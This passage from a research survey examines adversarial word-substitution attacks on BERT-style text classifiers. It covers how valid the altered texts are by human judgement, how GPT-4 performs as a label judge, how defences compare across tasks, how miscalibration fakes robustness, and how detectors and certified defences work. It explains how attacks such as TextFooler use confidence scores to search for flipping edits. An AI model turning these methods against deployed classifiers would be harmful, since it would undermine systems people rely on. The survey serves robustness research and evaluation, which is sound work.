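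which gives $f \approx 0.22$. Alternatively, some texts may have become so muddled that readers could only guess. If guessing explains the whole drop, about 44% of the altered texts were in that state. The truth is probably a mixture.

The average hides large differences between attacks.

| Attack | Correctly labelled | Meaning preserved (1–4) | Judged computer-altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 1.70 | 50.6% |
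| CLARE | 55.4% | 1.70 | 55.9% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 1.99 | 68.5% |
| BERTAttack | 71.1% | 2.07 | 63.9% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 2.09 | 65.5% |
| FGA | 84.2% | 2.67 | 46.5% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 | 61.5% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 2.09 | 63.9% |
| IGA | 87.5% | 2.58 | 59.1% |
| Unaltered originals | 88.8% | – | 21.4% |

BAE, CLARE and BERTAttack take their replacement words from a language model that fills in blanks with words that fit the sentence. "Terrible" fits "a ___ film" just as well as "wonderful" does, which probably explains why participants labelled BAE's and CLARE's texts only slightly more accurately than chance. It also explains why, in the last column, BAE's texts were among the least suspicious of the nine but also the least valid. An attack can therefore produce natural-looking text by letting the correct label change.

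For TextFooler, FGA (a faster version of the genetic attack), IGA and Kuleshov, Dyrmishi and colleagues found no significant difference from the originals in how often texts kept their correct label, but this doesn't prove there is none. With 378 participants labelling five altered texts each, each attack received roughly 210 judgements, so TextFooler's true rate could plausibly be as much as eight points below that of the originals or a couple of points above it. Still, a large majority of its altered reviews kept their label, even though participants rated their meaning as only partly preserved. The two attacks that fell well short of Morris and colleagues' threshold for preserving meaning do fairly well at keeping the correct label.

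The study measured naturalness separately, and every attack did badly. Participants judged 60.3% of altered texts to be computer-altered, against 21.4% of originals, and they identified 52.4% of the altered words when told how many there were. Texts with more altered words looked more suspicious and less clear, but the number of altered words had no detectable effect on whether people gave the right label. Participants also reported new grammatical errors in 40.6% of the altered texts, whereas LanguageTool found errors in only 17.7%. TFAdjusted's rate of zero new errors was measured with LanguageTool, so human readers might well have found some.

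### When people write the attack

A person who understands a review might be expected to find better substitutions than a program, which can satisfy a similarity threshold without understanding the text. Mozes and colleagues recruited 43 crowd workers to attack a RoBERTa model. The model, a successor of BERT, classified 93.8% of IMDB's test reviews correctly. The workers could replace single words but not add or delete any. An interface highlighted the words that most influenced the model's prediction and showed how the model's confidence changed after each replacement.

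With no constraints on the changes, the crowd workers fooled the model on 86% of reviews. When instructed to preserve the meaning and grammar, they succeeded on 48.8% of 170 reviews. Academic researchers with experience in language processing did worse than they did.

Mozes and colleagues also ran four automatic attacks on the same 170 reviews and had a separate group of people rate the sentiment of all the altered reviews.

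| Attacker | ASR | Successful texts that kept their sentiment | Average queries per such text |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 11 |
| Genetic (faster version) | 38.2% | 86% | 3,558 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 293 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 515 |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 140,956 |

The workers were told to preserve the meaning, but in 42% of the cases where they fooled the model, they had also changed the review's sentiment as other readers saw it. Making a negative review more positive is the easiest way to get a model to label it positive, and the workers could see a score that improved with each step towards the wrong label.

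(The sentiment figures leave out texts whose average rating was exactly neutral, 80 in all, so they may flatter every attacker a little. The query counts for people leave out the queries that produced the highlighting.)

Among successful texts that kept their sentiment, readers also found no significant difference in naturalness between the human attacks and any of the automatic ones. BAE introduced grammatical errors in 92% of reviews, the highest share of any attack, compared with 35% for people.

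BAE kept the sentiment of 82% of the reviews here, but participants in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study correctly labelled only 55% of BAE's texts. Length is a likely reason for the difference. The workers attacked IMDB reviews without a 50-word limit, and a long review can keep its sentiment even when an adjective or two is reversed. The studies also used different victim models and chose examples differently, so length may not explain the whole difference.

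### Do strict thresholds reject valid examples?

Morris and colleagues' thresholds of 0.9 and 0.98 may throw out many good adversarial examples along with the bad ones. If so, TFAdjusted's success rates of 5% to 15% understate how fragile the models are.

Some of the edits that the strict rules blocked are harmless. One Rotten Tomatoes review tells readers who dislike religious films to stay away, and adds that "this could be a passable date film". TextFooler changed "passable" to "presentable", and BERT switched from negative to positive. No reader would take the new version for a rave, but TFAdjusted's attack on this sentence failed. The rules seem right to block other edits, such as TextFooler's change of "beautifully articulated portrayals" to "terribly jointed portrayals", which turns praise into criticism.

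The human studies allow a rough estimate of how common each case is. On Rotten Tomatoes, TextFooler fooled BERT on 86.6% of the inputs that BERT first got right. If people correctly label 85.9% of its altered texts, then about 74% of those inputs have an altered version that fools BERT and keeps its label. TFAdjusted found one for at most 10.6%. On IMDB, the figures from Mozes and colleagues give about 92% for TextFooler, compared with 13.9% for TFAdjusted. These calculations combine different victim models and samples, and assume the validity rate in one study holds in another. But the gap is too wide for modest errors to close. Even the crowd workers, who made far fewer queries than any program, found sentiment-preserving changes that fooled the model on about 28% of reviews.

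For sentiment, the reply seems correct if validity means keeping the label. Morris and colleagues also required the text to keep its meaning, and a review changed from "romantic" to "sappy" fails that standard even if it remains positive. Their bar also applies to an average. A batch that averages 3.28 can contain many texts that score above 4, and a threshold strict enough to raise the average above 4 will discard some of them. A more direct test would have people label a mix of original texts and altered texts that pass the loose rules but fail the strict ones.

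None of this supports TextFooler's published success rates on inference. In the three human studies, people judged only altered reviews, and an eight-word hypothesis lacks the redundancy that helps a review keep its label when words are changed.

### A language model as judge

Having people label thousands of altered texts is slow and expensive, so some researchers have used a language model instead. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) ran five attacks on 19 models with 60 million to 13 billion parameters. The models were trained for two tasks, inference on MNLI and sorting news items by topic on AGNews. The researchers took 100 examples from each dataset and had GPT-4 decide the correct label of each altered text.

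They defined the *label-altering rate* as the share of attacked inputs whose correct label has changed:

$$\text{LAR} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{C}} \mathbb{1}\left[\,y_g(\text{pert}(x)) \neq y_g(x)\,\right].$$

Here $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of inputs that the victim model got right before alteration, $\text{pert}(x)$ is the altered version of $x$, and $y_g$ is the correct label, which for altered texts is GPT-4's answer.

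On MNLI, the rate averaged about 40% for three of the five attacks. It was higher for BAE and lower for DeepWordBug, which only misspells words. On AGNews, it ranged from 11% to 32%. This difference between the tasks is expected. A news item about a football match contains many words related to sport, and an attack has to change several of them before a reader would classify it as business.

To check how far GPT-4's answers can be trusted, one of the researchers labelled 100 altered texts by hand for each of two attacks on each dataset.

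| Dataset and attack | Texts the researcher could not label | Agreement with GPT-4 on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, TextFooler | 35% | 80.0% |
| MNLI, DeepWordBug | 17% | 84.3% |
| AGNews, TextFooler | 12% | 98.9% |
| AGNews, DeepWordBug | 4% | 95.8% |

From this check, Gupta and colleagues put GPT-4's error rate at 10–20%. Errors of that size inflate the label-altering rate, because a judge that mislabels a text whose answer hasn't changed will report a change. Suppose the judge errs at a rate $e$ on all texts, and that when the label really has changed, half of its errors happen to land back on the original label (inference has three labels, so there are two wrong ones to choose from). A measured rate of 40% then corresponds to a true rate of

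$$f = \frac{0.40 - e}{1 - 1.5\,e},$$

which is 35% if $e$ is 10% and 29% if $e$ is 20%. That is still a great many invalid examples, but noticeably fewer than 40%.

This correction assumes that the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the attack, which is doubtful. An edit chosen because it misleads one language model may mislead another, and the judge would then mistake a successful attack for a change in the correct label. The texts that the researcher could not label are a separate problem. They made up more than a third of the sample for TextFooler on MNLI, either because the substitutions had made them incomprehensible or because two labels seemed equally good. GPT-4 has to label them anyway. The researcher and GPT-4 gave the same label to 52 of the 100 texts.

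Gupta and colleagues also proposed a stricter success rate, which counts an attack only if the correct label still applies and a detector does not flag the text as altered. On this measure, TextFooler's success rate against one MNLI model, GPT2-XL, fell from 94.9% to 6%. If labels changed at the average rate, that would explain less than half of the drop. Most of the rest must come from the detector, which the researchers had trained on TextFooler's output, so the 6% does not measure the share of valid attacks.

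### When people disagree about the original

All of these checks assume that the original text's label is correct, which is sometimes a mistake for inference. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 new labels for each of 1,514 SNLI pairs and 1,599 MNLI pairs. They chose pairs on which only three of the five original labels had agreed. To keep out careless workers, they screened everyone with easy pairs on which earlier workers had been almost unanimous, and included more such pairs throughout the work.

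The new majority label differed from the official one for 25% of the relabelled SNLI pairs and 32% of the relabelled MNLI pairs. The changed labels make up 3.8% and 5.1% of the full development sets, though the true shares may be somewhat higher because Nie and colleagues relabelled only the disputed pairs.

In one SNLI pair, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. The official label is entailment, but 93 of the 100 new workers chose neutral (the headphones might be silent). In another pair, a person glides under a huge parachute at sunrise, and the hypothesis is that the person "is falling to safety with the parachute". The workers split 50 to 50 between entailment and neutral.

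More labels don't always establish the correct answer. Nie and colleagues had a separate group label 200 pairs from each dataset, 100 times per pair. The two groups' majority labels matched for 94% of the SNLI pairs but only 86% of the MNLI pairs.

Models do badly on the items that people disagree about. When Nie and colleagues grouped the relabelled inference pairs by how much people agreed, the models' accuracy fell from about 90% in the groups with the most agreement to about 50% in those with the least. If a model labels the parachute pair "entailment" and an attack changes its answer to "neutral", the attack counts as a success, although half of all readers would have answered "neutral" to the original text.

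Disagreement among readers also distorts checks on validity. If one reader labels an original and another labels the altered version, their labels may differ even when the edit was harmless. Two independent readers would disagree about 13% of the time on the headphones pair and 50% of the time on the parachute pair. A study of altered inference items therefore needs several readers per text, and they need to label the originals too, as Dyrmishi and colleagues' participants did for reviews. The attack's effect can then be measured as the shift between the two sets of answers.

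## Can the standard tasks show which defence is better?

Most defences change how a model is trained, and training depends partly on chance. The program picks some starting values at random and shuffles the training examples, and a number called the *seed* fixes these choices. Training with the same defence but two different seeds gives two models, and one may be noticeably harder to attack than the other. Comparing defences therefore requires training several models with each defence, using different seeds, as well as having enough test inputs.

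### The dispute over adversarial training

Alzantot and colleagues retrained their model on examples from their genetic attack and found no significant gain in robustness. A year later, Jin and colleagues retrained BERT on TextFooler's examples and reported that it had become harder to attack. Morris and colleagues then tried adversarial training on the Rotten Tomatoes dataset with five seeds and also found no significant change.

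The choice of model may explain part of this. Alzantot and colleagues' sentiment classifier was an LSTM, an older kind of network than BERT. But Jin and colleagues used BERT and TextFooler, as did Morris and colleagues. The later result is an average over five seeds, which counts in its favour because an average is less likely to reflect one lucky run, but it covers only one small dataset.

Training on invalid examples may also harm a model. Morris and colleagues found that training on TextFooler's examples lowered the model's accuracy, while training on examples from TFAdjusted, their stricter version, did not. The altered texts keep their original labels, so a model trained on the review with the "surprisingly sappy motorbike" learns to treat the phrase as praise.

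A later experiment suggests that the answer depends on which attack supplies the training examples and which is used for testing. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) trained DeBERTa, a more recent relative of BERT, on data enlarged with DeepWordBug's misspellings. On Rotten Tomatoes, its accuracy under attack rose from 20.1% to 37.4% against DeepWordBug, but only from 17.8% to 22.4% against TextFooler. On tweets labelled by emotion, it rose from 8.3% to 29.5% against DeepWordBug but fell from 5.8% to 4.7% against TextFooler.

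This shows that a defence can look strong against one attack and nearly useless against another on the same sentences. It doesn't settle the dispute, because Jin and colleagues used TextFooler for both training and testing.

### Defences under one set of rules

Early papers on defences were hard to compare because each set its own limits on the attacker. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, tested eleven defences under the same rules, with BERT as the undefended baseline. They used two datasets (AGNews and IMDB) and three attacks (TextFooler, BERT-Attack and TextBugger).

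| Limit on the attacker | AGNews (44 words on average) | IMDB (208 words on average) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity | At least 0.84 | At least 0.84 |
| Candidate replacements per word | At most 50 | At most 50 |
| Share of words changed | At most 30% | At most 10% |
| Query budget for a text of average length | 2,200 | 10,400 |

Without a limit on replacements, some attacks will change every word in a sentence, and no defence can withstand that. To avoid this floor effect, Li and colleagues set a limit, which they chose by raising it until after-attack accuracy almost stopped falling. They also gave the defences no access to the attacker's list of synonyms, since a real defender can't control which words an attacker uses.

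The rules were looser about validity, with a similarity threshold of 0.84, well below the 0.98 that Morris and colleagues chose from human ratings. TextFooler and TextBugger also drew their replacements from GloVe, a set of word vectors based on which words appear near each other, in which opposites such as "good" and "bad" often have similar vectors. Some of the errors counted against a defence were therefore probably correct answers to texts whose meaning had changed.

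The AGNews scores cover three of the defences. Data augmentation is adversarial training on an enlarged dataset. MixADA also trains on blends of examples. PGD shifts the word vectors during training in the direction that most increases the model's error. This is much quicker than searching for real replacement words.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | After TextFooler | After TextBugger | After BERT-Attack |
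|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 19.1% | 23.5% | 27.2% |
| Data augmentation | 94.4% | 38.6% | 43.3% | 42.9% |
| MixADA | 94.3% | 37.5% | 36.4% | 39.1% |
| PGD | 94.7% | 24.8% | 26.7% | 39.4% |

All three defences helped against every attack and barely reduced clean accuracy. But MixADA led PGD by 12.7 points under TextFooler, while the two were level under BERT-Attack. A researcher who tested with only one of these attacks would have reached a different view of PGD depending on which one they chose.

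Li and colleagues obtained their best results with FreeLB++, their variant of an existing defence, FreeLB. Like PGD, FreeLB trains on shifted word vectors. FreeLB++ searches further from the original vectors and takes more steps. On AGNews under TextFooler, it scored 13.6 points above the best earlier method.

### Do defences keep their rank across tasks?

Four years later, Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, objected that the earlier benchmark covered only text classification. They tested seven existing defences and one of their own on six datasets:

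- SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes, for sentiment
- MRPC, in which the model decides whether two sentences mean the same
- SciTail, an inference dataset built from science questions
- SIQA and CSQA, multiple-choice questions about social situations and everyday knowledge

Wang and Lin attacked BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and BGE-M3, which have 109 to 567 million parameters. They left out general assistants because the small ones they tried were less accurate even before any attack. For example, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters got 76.9% of MRPC right when simply prompted, compared with 84.4% for a fine-tuned BERT. They ran TextFooler and TextBugger on whole test sets rather than samples, using the TextAttack library's default settings. For the commonsense questions, they reported results only for TextFooler against RoBERTa.

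RoBERTa's after-attack accuracy under TextFooler is the one measure available for all six datasets.

| Defence | SST-2 | Rotten Tomatoes | MRPC | SciTail | SIQA | CSQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 6.8% | 6.1% | 42.8% | 58.0% | 48.2% |
| PGD | 8.8% | 6.3% | 5.3% | 43.3% | 58.4% | 48.0% |
| FreeLB | 6.4% | 5.5% | 6.4% | 44.2% | 59.0% | 48.7% |
| TAVAT | 9.2% | 6.2% | 10.0% | 46.4% | 62.3% | 48.5% |
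| Flooding-X | 5.4% | 7.8% | 4.8% | 43.3% | 58.0% | 47.4% |
| Label smoothing | 11.6% | 20.8% | 9.2% | 45.6% | 59.8% | 48.5% |
| Adversarial label smoothing | 23.5% | 17.1% | 10.6% | 44.2% | 59.8% | 46.8% |
| TTSO | 45.6% | 42.4% | 46.4% | 51.3% | 59.2% | 49.1% |
| TTSO++ | 48.9% | 43.4% | 50.4% | 53.2% | 63.0% | 50.9% |

TAVAT also shifts word vectors. Flooding-X stops the training error from falling too low, and label smoothing trains the model towards a target somewhat below 100% confidence. Raina and colleagues' TTSO changes how the model's confidence is calculated during training, and TTSO++ is a variant by Wang and Lin.

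TTSO++ comes first on every dataset, and TTSO comes second on all but SIQA, where it comes fifth. The order of the other six defences varies much more across datasets. A rank correlation is 1 if the defences rank in the same order on two datasets and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. For these six, the rank correlation with SST-2 is 0.89 for MRPC, 0.75 for SIQA, 0.54 for Rotten Tomatoes, 0.37 for SciTail and −0.26 for CSQA.

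Differences between tasks can't be the whole explanation, because SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes both consist of single sentences from film reviews. Adversarial label smoothing beat ordinary label smoothing by 12 points on SST-2 and lost to it by 4 on Rotten Tomatoes. With DeBERTa instead of RoBERTa, it also lost on SST-2, by 6 points.

Many of the gaps between scores are too small to interpret. A rough calculation for two separate samples suggests that a gap must be about 2 points to be significant on Rotten Tomatoes, where most scores are near 6%, and about 4 points on CSQA, where most are near 50%. A paired test might detect smaller gaps. On Rotten Tomatoes, the undefended model, PGD, FreeLB, TAVAT and Flooding-X are all within 2.3 points of each other. On CSQA, the best and worst of the eight defences are 4.1 points apart.

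That calculation leaves out variation between training runs. Wang and Lin report one figure per cell and no spread across seeds. Raina and colleagues repeated their training of DeBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes. Under TextFooler, the standard deviation between runs was 0.5 points for both the undefended model and PGD, 1.7 for FreeLB and 2.2 for another defence, ASCC. A lead of a point or two in a single run is therefore weak evidence that one defence is better.

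The attack also rarely succeeds on the commonsense questions, which leaves a defence little to prevent. TextFooler succeeded on only 19% of the questions that the undefended RoBERTa first got right, compared with 92% of the SST-2 sentences. It made just 12 to 16 queries on average, compared with 89 on SST-2, which suggests that it found few words it could change.

Scores from different papers are even harder to compare. An undefended BERT attacked with TextFooler on Rotten Tomatoes had an after-attack accuracy of 3.9% in Wang and Lin's benchmark, 11.5% in Jin and colleagues' original study and 21.0% in Raina and colleagues' experiments. Clean accuracy was between 85% and 86% in all three. A defence that scored 20% could therefore appear to help a great deal or not at all, depending on which baseline it was compared with.

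Even so, on sentiment and paraphrase the two TTSO methods lead the rest by 19 points or more, which chance can't explain.

### Confidence scores that mislead the attack

An attack such as TextFooler uses small changes in the victim model's confidence to guide its search. If those changes disappear, the attack fails even though adversarial examples still exist.

A classifier first computes a raw number, or *logit*, for each label, and then converts the logits into confidence scores that add up to 1. The conversion can include a *temperature* $T$:

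$$P(c \mid x; T) = \frac{\exp(l_c/T)}{\sum_i \exp(l_i/T)},$$

where $l_c$ is the logit for label $c$. The usual temperature is 1. A lower one pushes the top score towards 100%, and a higher one evens the scores out. Neither changes which label has the highest score, so the model's answers stay the same.

In an invented two-label model, the correct label leads by 4 in logits, which gives a confidence of 98.2% at $T = 1$. Deleting an important word cuts the lead to 2 and the confidence to 88.1%, while deleting an unimportant word cuts them to 3.8 and 97.8%. TextFooler can easily identify the important word from these scores. At $T = 0.1$, all three scores differ from 100% by less than a millionth of a percentage point. Software that keeps about seven digits would store them all as exactly 1, and the attack would have no basis for ranking the words.

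When Raina and colleagues lowered the temperature of a DeBERTa model for Rotten Tomatoes at test time, its after-attack accuracy under TextFooler rose from 17.8% to 54.4%, although the change did not alter the model's answer to any possible text. On 1,000 AGNews items, the same change raised after-attack accuracy from 31.6% to 84.8%. The rankings of words by importance with and without the change had an average correlation of only 0.29. Jin and colleagues had also weakened TextFooler by making it choose words at random.

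A model is *miscalibrated* when its confidence doesn't match how often it is right, and a developer can cause this by accident. One cause that Raina and colleagues identified is gradient normalisation, which rescales every training update to the same length. It made an ordinarily trained model almost 100% confident about nearly everything, and it did the same to models trained with PGD. The developers of the PGD models could easily have credited their defence for the result.

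The correction takes three steps. The tester finds the temperature $T_a$ at which the model's confidence best fits a set of labelled validation texts:

$$T_a = \underset{T}{\arg\min} \sum_i -\log P(c_i^* \mid x_i; T),$$

where $c_i^*$ is the correct label of text $x_i$. The tester then runs the attack on the model with its logits divided by $T_a$, and finally tries the resulting texts on the original model. Any text that fools the rescaled model also fools the original, since both give the same answers.

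| DeBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes, under TextFooler | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 17.8% | 17.8% |
| The same model at a very low test temperature | 54.4% | 17.8% |
| Ordinary training with gradient normalisation | 47.2% | 18.8% |
| PGD with gradient normalisation | 58.0% | 17.7% |

Fitting the temperature on validation texts worked less well for models with very low confidence. For these models, Raina and colleagues instead searched for the temperature at which a trial attack did the most damage. This method is slower, but it removed nearly all of the apparent gain.

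This false robustness might protect against a real attacker who sees only rounded confidence scores, because the correction needs the logits. Examples made against an ordinary model also did less damage to an overconfident one than the corrected attack did, leaving accuracy at 52.5% under TextFooler rather than 18.4%. But distorting the scores gives no protection against an attacker with decision-only access, who doesn't use them.

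### How much of TTSO's lead is real?

TTSO trains the model at a high temperature. Dividing the logits by 10, for example, brings the probabilities closer together during training, so the model learns to space its logits further apart. Raina and colleagues hoped that the larger gap would make answers harder to flip and that no rescaling could undo this. But a model with widely spaced logits is extremely confident once the temperature returns to 1, so it can mislead an attack in the way just described.

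With a training temperature of 200, after-attack accuracy on Rotten Tomatoes was 56.6% before the correction and 26.8% after it. Ordinary training with gradient normalisation reached 18.8%, so the correction reduced the apparent improvement from about 38 points to about 8.

Wang and Lin attribute the success of TTSO and TTSO++ to countering the illusion of robustness, but they do not describe correcting the temperature at test time. Both groups tested DeBERTa with a training temperature of 10 against TextFooler. In Wang and Lin's benchmark, TTSO raised after-attack accuracy by 38 points on Rotten Tomatoes and 48 on MRPC. In Raina and colleagues' corrected tests, the gains were 4 and 5 points. The baselines differ, so the gains are not directly comparable, but most of TTSO's lead in the benchmark most likely comes from disrupting the attack. Repeating the benchmark with the temperature correction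 would settle the question.

The corrected gains also vary by task. The table gives the mean after-attack accuracy under TextFooler and the standard deviation across three seeds. In CoLA, the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical, and in QNLI, whether a passage contains the answer to a question.

| Task | Ordinary temperature | High temperature | Value used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | 18.8 ± 0.5% | 23.2 ± 2.7% | 10 |
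| CoLA | 5.4 ± 0.4% | 9.2 ± 0.5% | 10 |
| MRPC | 38.8 ± 3.9% | 43.9 ± 5.6% | 10 |
| QNLI | 20.7 ± 3.2% | 18.9 ± 1.6% | 10 |
| Emotion in tweets | 6.5 ± 1.3% | 6.4 ± 1.6% | 20 |
| AGNews | 29.5 ± 0.2% | 23.5 ± 2.1% | 20 |

Only the gains on CoLA and Rotten Tomatoes are large compared with the spread between runs. The defence made results worse on AGNews, but when Raina and colleagues trained on only 10,000 AGNews items, it raised the score from 32.3% to 38.3%. The amount of training data can therefore reverse the ranking of two methods on the same task.

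TTSO++ poses a separate puzzle. It sets the temperature for each text by the formula

$$T = 10 + 0.5\,H(p),$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy of the model's scores, a measure of its uncertainty. With two labels, entropy can't exceed $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, so the temperature always lies between 10 and 10.35. TTSO uses exactly 10. Yet TTSO++ scored higher in all 24 comparisons across BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa on the four two-label datasets, by 0.2 to 4.1 points. Chance would usually favour each method some of the time, but so small a change in temperature seems unlikely to produce gains of that size. Wang and Lin also describe the adjustment in two opposite ways, once as lowering the temperature for uncertain cases and once as raising it. Several seeds per method would show whether the gain is real.

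### Detectors tested on familiar attacks

In symbols, the stricter success rate that Gupta and colleagues proposed, which combines a label check with a detector, is

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{revised}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{C}} \mathbb{1}\big[\,y_p(x') \neq y_g(x) \,\wedge\, \text{detect}(x') = \text{real} \,\wedge\, y_g(x') = y_g(x)\,\big].$$

Here $x'$ is the altered text, $y_p$ is the victim's prediction, and $\text{detect}$ is the output of a BERT model trained to tell original texts from TextFooler's versions. As before, $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of texts that the victim originally classified correctly, and $y_g$ is the correct label.

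TextFooler's success rate against GPT2-XL on MNLI fell from 94.9% to 6%, but the 6% figure comes from a sample of only 100 texts. That is about six successes at most, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 13%.

A detector that rejects every text would bring the revised rate to zero, so the rate should be reported with the share of unaltered texts that the detector wrongly flags. This share was 6.61% on MNLI and 0.83% on AGNews. Gupta and colleagues took these figures as a sign that the system still works, but that depends on how common attacks are. If one text in 1,000 is an attack, the detector would wrongly flag about 66 unaltered texts on MNLI, and about 8 on AGNews, for each attack it could catch.

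The detector was also built with knowledge of TextFooler, whereas TextFooler had searched only for texts that fool the classifier. On MNLI, the detector caught 40% to 84% of valid, successful examples from the other attacks, except BAE, for which it caught a smaller share. These attacks weren't adapted to the detector either. An attacker who could query the detector could search for texts that fool both it and the classifier. The 6% therefore describes how one detector performs against an attacker who doesn't know it exists, and it can't be ranked against the score of a defence that the attacker targeted directly.

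### What a certificate guarantees

For word substitution, the edits that a certified defence covers come from a list of permitted substitutes. Let $S(w_i)$ be the list for the $i$th word, including the word itself. For a text of $L$ words with correct label $y$, the proof shows that

$$F(x') = y \quad \text{for every } x' \in S(w_1) \times S(w_2) \times \cdots \times S(w_L).$$

This covers every combination of listed substitutes.

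One way to get the proof is *interval bound propagation*, which Jia and colleagues used on LSTMs in 2019. For each word, the program finds the lowest and highest value that any listed substitute takes in each coordinate of the word vector. It then works out, layer by layer, how far those ranges could move the network's output. If a layer computes $z = Wv + b$, and the input $v$ lies within a distance $r$ of a centre $m$ in each coordinate, then $z$ lies within $|W|\,r$ of $Wm + b$, where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. The text is certified if the lowest possible final score for the correct label is above the highest possible score for every other label.

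The ranges include many points that don't correspond to any real word, and they tend to widen from layer to layer. The method may therefore fail to prove that a model is safe on a text even when it is.

The guarantee also holds only for substitutes on the list. According to Li and colleagues, all but one of the certified defences they surveyed assume that the defender knows how the attacker generates synonyms. The proof doesn't apply if an attacker uses a different thesaurus, takes replacements from a language model as BERT-Attack does, misspells words or inserts new ones. A longer list covers more attackers, but it widens the ranges and makes fewer texts certifiable. It may also include words that change the correct answer. If "sappy" is on the list for "romantic", a certified model must classify the review as positive whichever word appears.

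The exception is RanMASK, which takes a vote over randomly masked copies of the text. A simple version of the argument shows why it needs no list. Suppose each copy leaves $m$ of the $L$ words visible and the attacker changes $R$ words. A copy that hides all the changed words is identical to a copy of the original text, so it gets the same label. The attacker can therefore affect at most this share of the votes:

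$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{L-R}{m} \Big/ \binom{L}{m}.$$

If the winning label has more than $\tfrac{1}{2} + \Delta$ of the votes, no change to $R$ words can defeat it, whatever the new words are. For an AGNews item of 44 words with 4 left visible, $\Delta$ is 9% for one changed word and 39% for five. A text whose label wins more than 89% of the votes is thus safe against any five substitutions. At seven words $\Delta$ exceeds 50%, and no certificate is possible. (In practice, the program estimates the vote from a sample of copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty.)

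RanMASK did best among the certified defences in Li and colleagues' benchmark, where none of them had access to the attacker's synonyms. But under the TextFooler attack on AGNews, it scored 13.6 points below FreeLB++, which has no certified guarantee.

Masking also suits redundant texts such as news items much better than inference pairs, where a hidden word such as "some" or "men" may decide the answer. Certified defences could therefore rank differently on inference than on AGNews.

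## Are the standard tasks too easy, and do harder versions help?

A model can do well on a task's unaltered items and still be easy to attack. In Wang and Lin's benchmark, RoBERTa was much more accurate on SST-2 than on the commonsense questions, yet TextFooler turned a far larger share of its correct answers into wrong ones on SST-2. Berger and colleagues' complaint that the benchmark tasks are too easy was also about how easily attacks succeed, which a harder task won't necessarily change.

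A better reason to look for harder tasks is that models can get many standard items right without doing the task.

### Guessing the label from half of the question

In natural language inference, nobody should be able to tell the correct label without reading the premise. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test items correctly and 52% to 54% of MNLI's. Always choosing the most common label would score about 35%. If the classifier labels every item with a usable cue correctly and guesses among three labels on the rest, its score is $k + (1-k)/3$, where $k$ is the share of items with a usable cue. $k$ is then about half for SNLI and 30% for MNLI.

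The cues come from habits of the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses. One SNLI premise reads "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock."

| Label | Hypothesis | Habit | Typical cue words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | There are at least three people on a loading dock. | Make details vaguer | "animal", "outdoors", "some", "at least" |
| Neutral | A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family. | Add a purpose or cause | "because", "popular", "first" |
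| Contradiction | A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks. | Negate something | "nobody", "no", "never" |

The instructions may have encouraged this. Their sample premise had two dogs running through a field, and the sample entailment was "There are animals outdoors." Length is also a cue, because entailed hypotheses in SNLI tend to be short and neutral ones long.

Gururangan and colleagues then split each test set into "easy" items, which their classifier got right, and "hard" items, which it got wrong. The best full model they tried scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy items and 72.7% on its hard ones. On MNLI (matched genres), the scores were 87.6% and 64.1%.

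Deleting the easy items doesn't solve the problem. If every contradiction containing "no" is deleted, the word becomes a cue that a hypothesis is neutral or entailed. Having language models write the items doesn't solve it either. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), classifiers that saw only the hypothesis also did well on machine-written items. Those trained on one model's hypotheses did much better on other models' hypotheses than on SNLI, which suggests that different models' writing has similar patterns.

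### What a shortcut does to an attack result

A model that relies on such cues can look more robust than it is. For example, it might label the last hypothesis in the table a contradiction only because of "not". TextFooler does not replace function words, which usually include "not". It can replace "money" and "sticks", but this does not change the model's answer, so the attack fails even though the model has ignored the premise.

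Cues can also make an attack succeed. A model might answer "entailment" to the first hypothesis because vague words such as "people" are common in entailed hypotheses. If an attack changes "people" to "individuals" and the answer flips, the error is real and the example is valid. But the attack has exploited a correlation that the model learned from one corpus, and a model trained on other data might not have learned it.

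Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, measured how much of a model's performance survives when a program deletes every noun from the test items. They reported the share of above-chance performance that remains,

$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{pert}} - c}{s_{\text{clean}} - c},$$

where $s_{\text{clean}}$ and $s_{\text{pert}}$ are the scores before and after the deletion and $c$ is the score from guessing. OLMo 3 32B, an open language model, scored 89.3% on MNLI and kept 70% of its above-chance performance without nouns, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 73%. Every model that answered directly kept 36% to 72% on MNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, a harder inference set whose writers had to fool a model.

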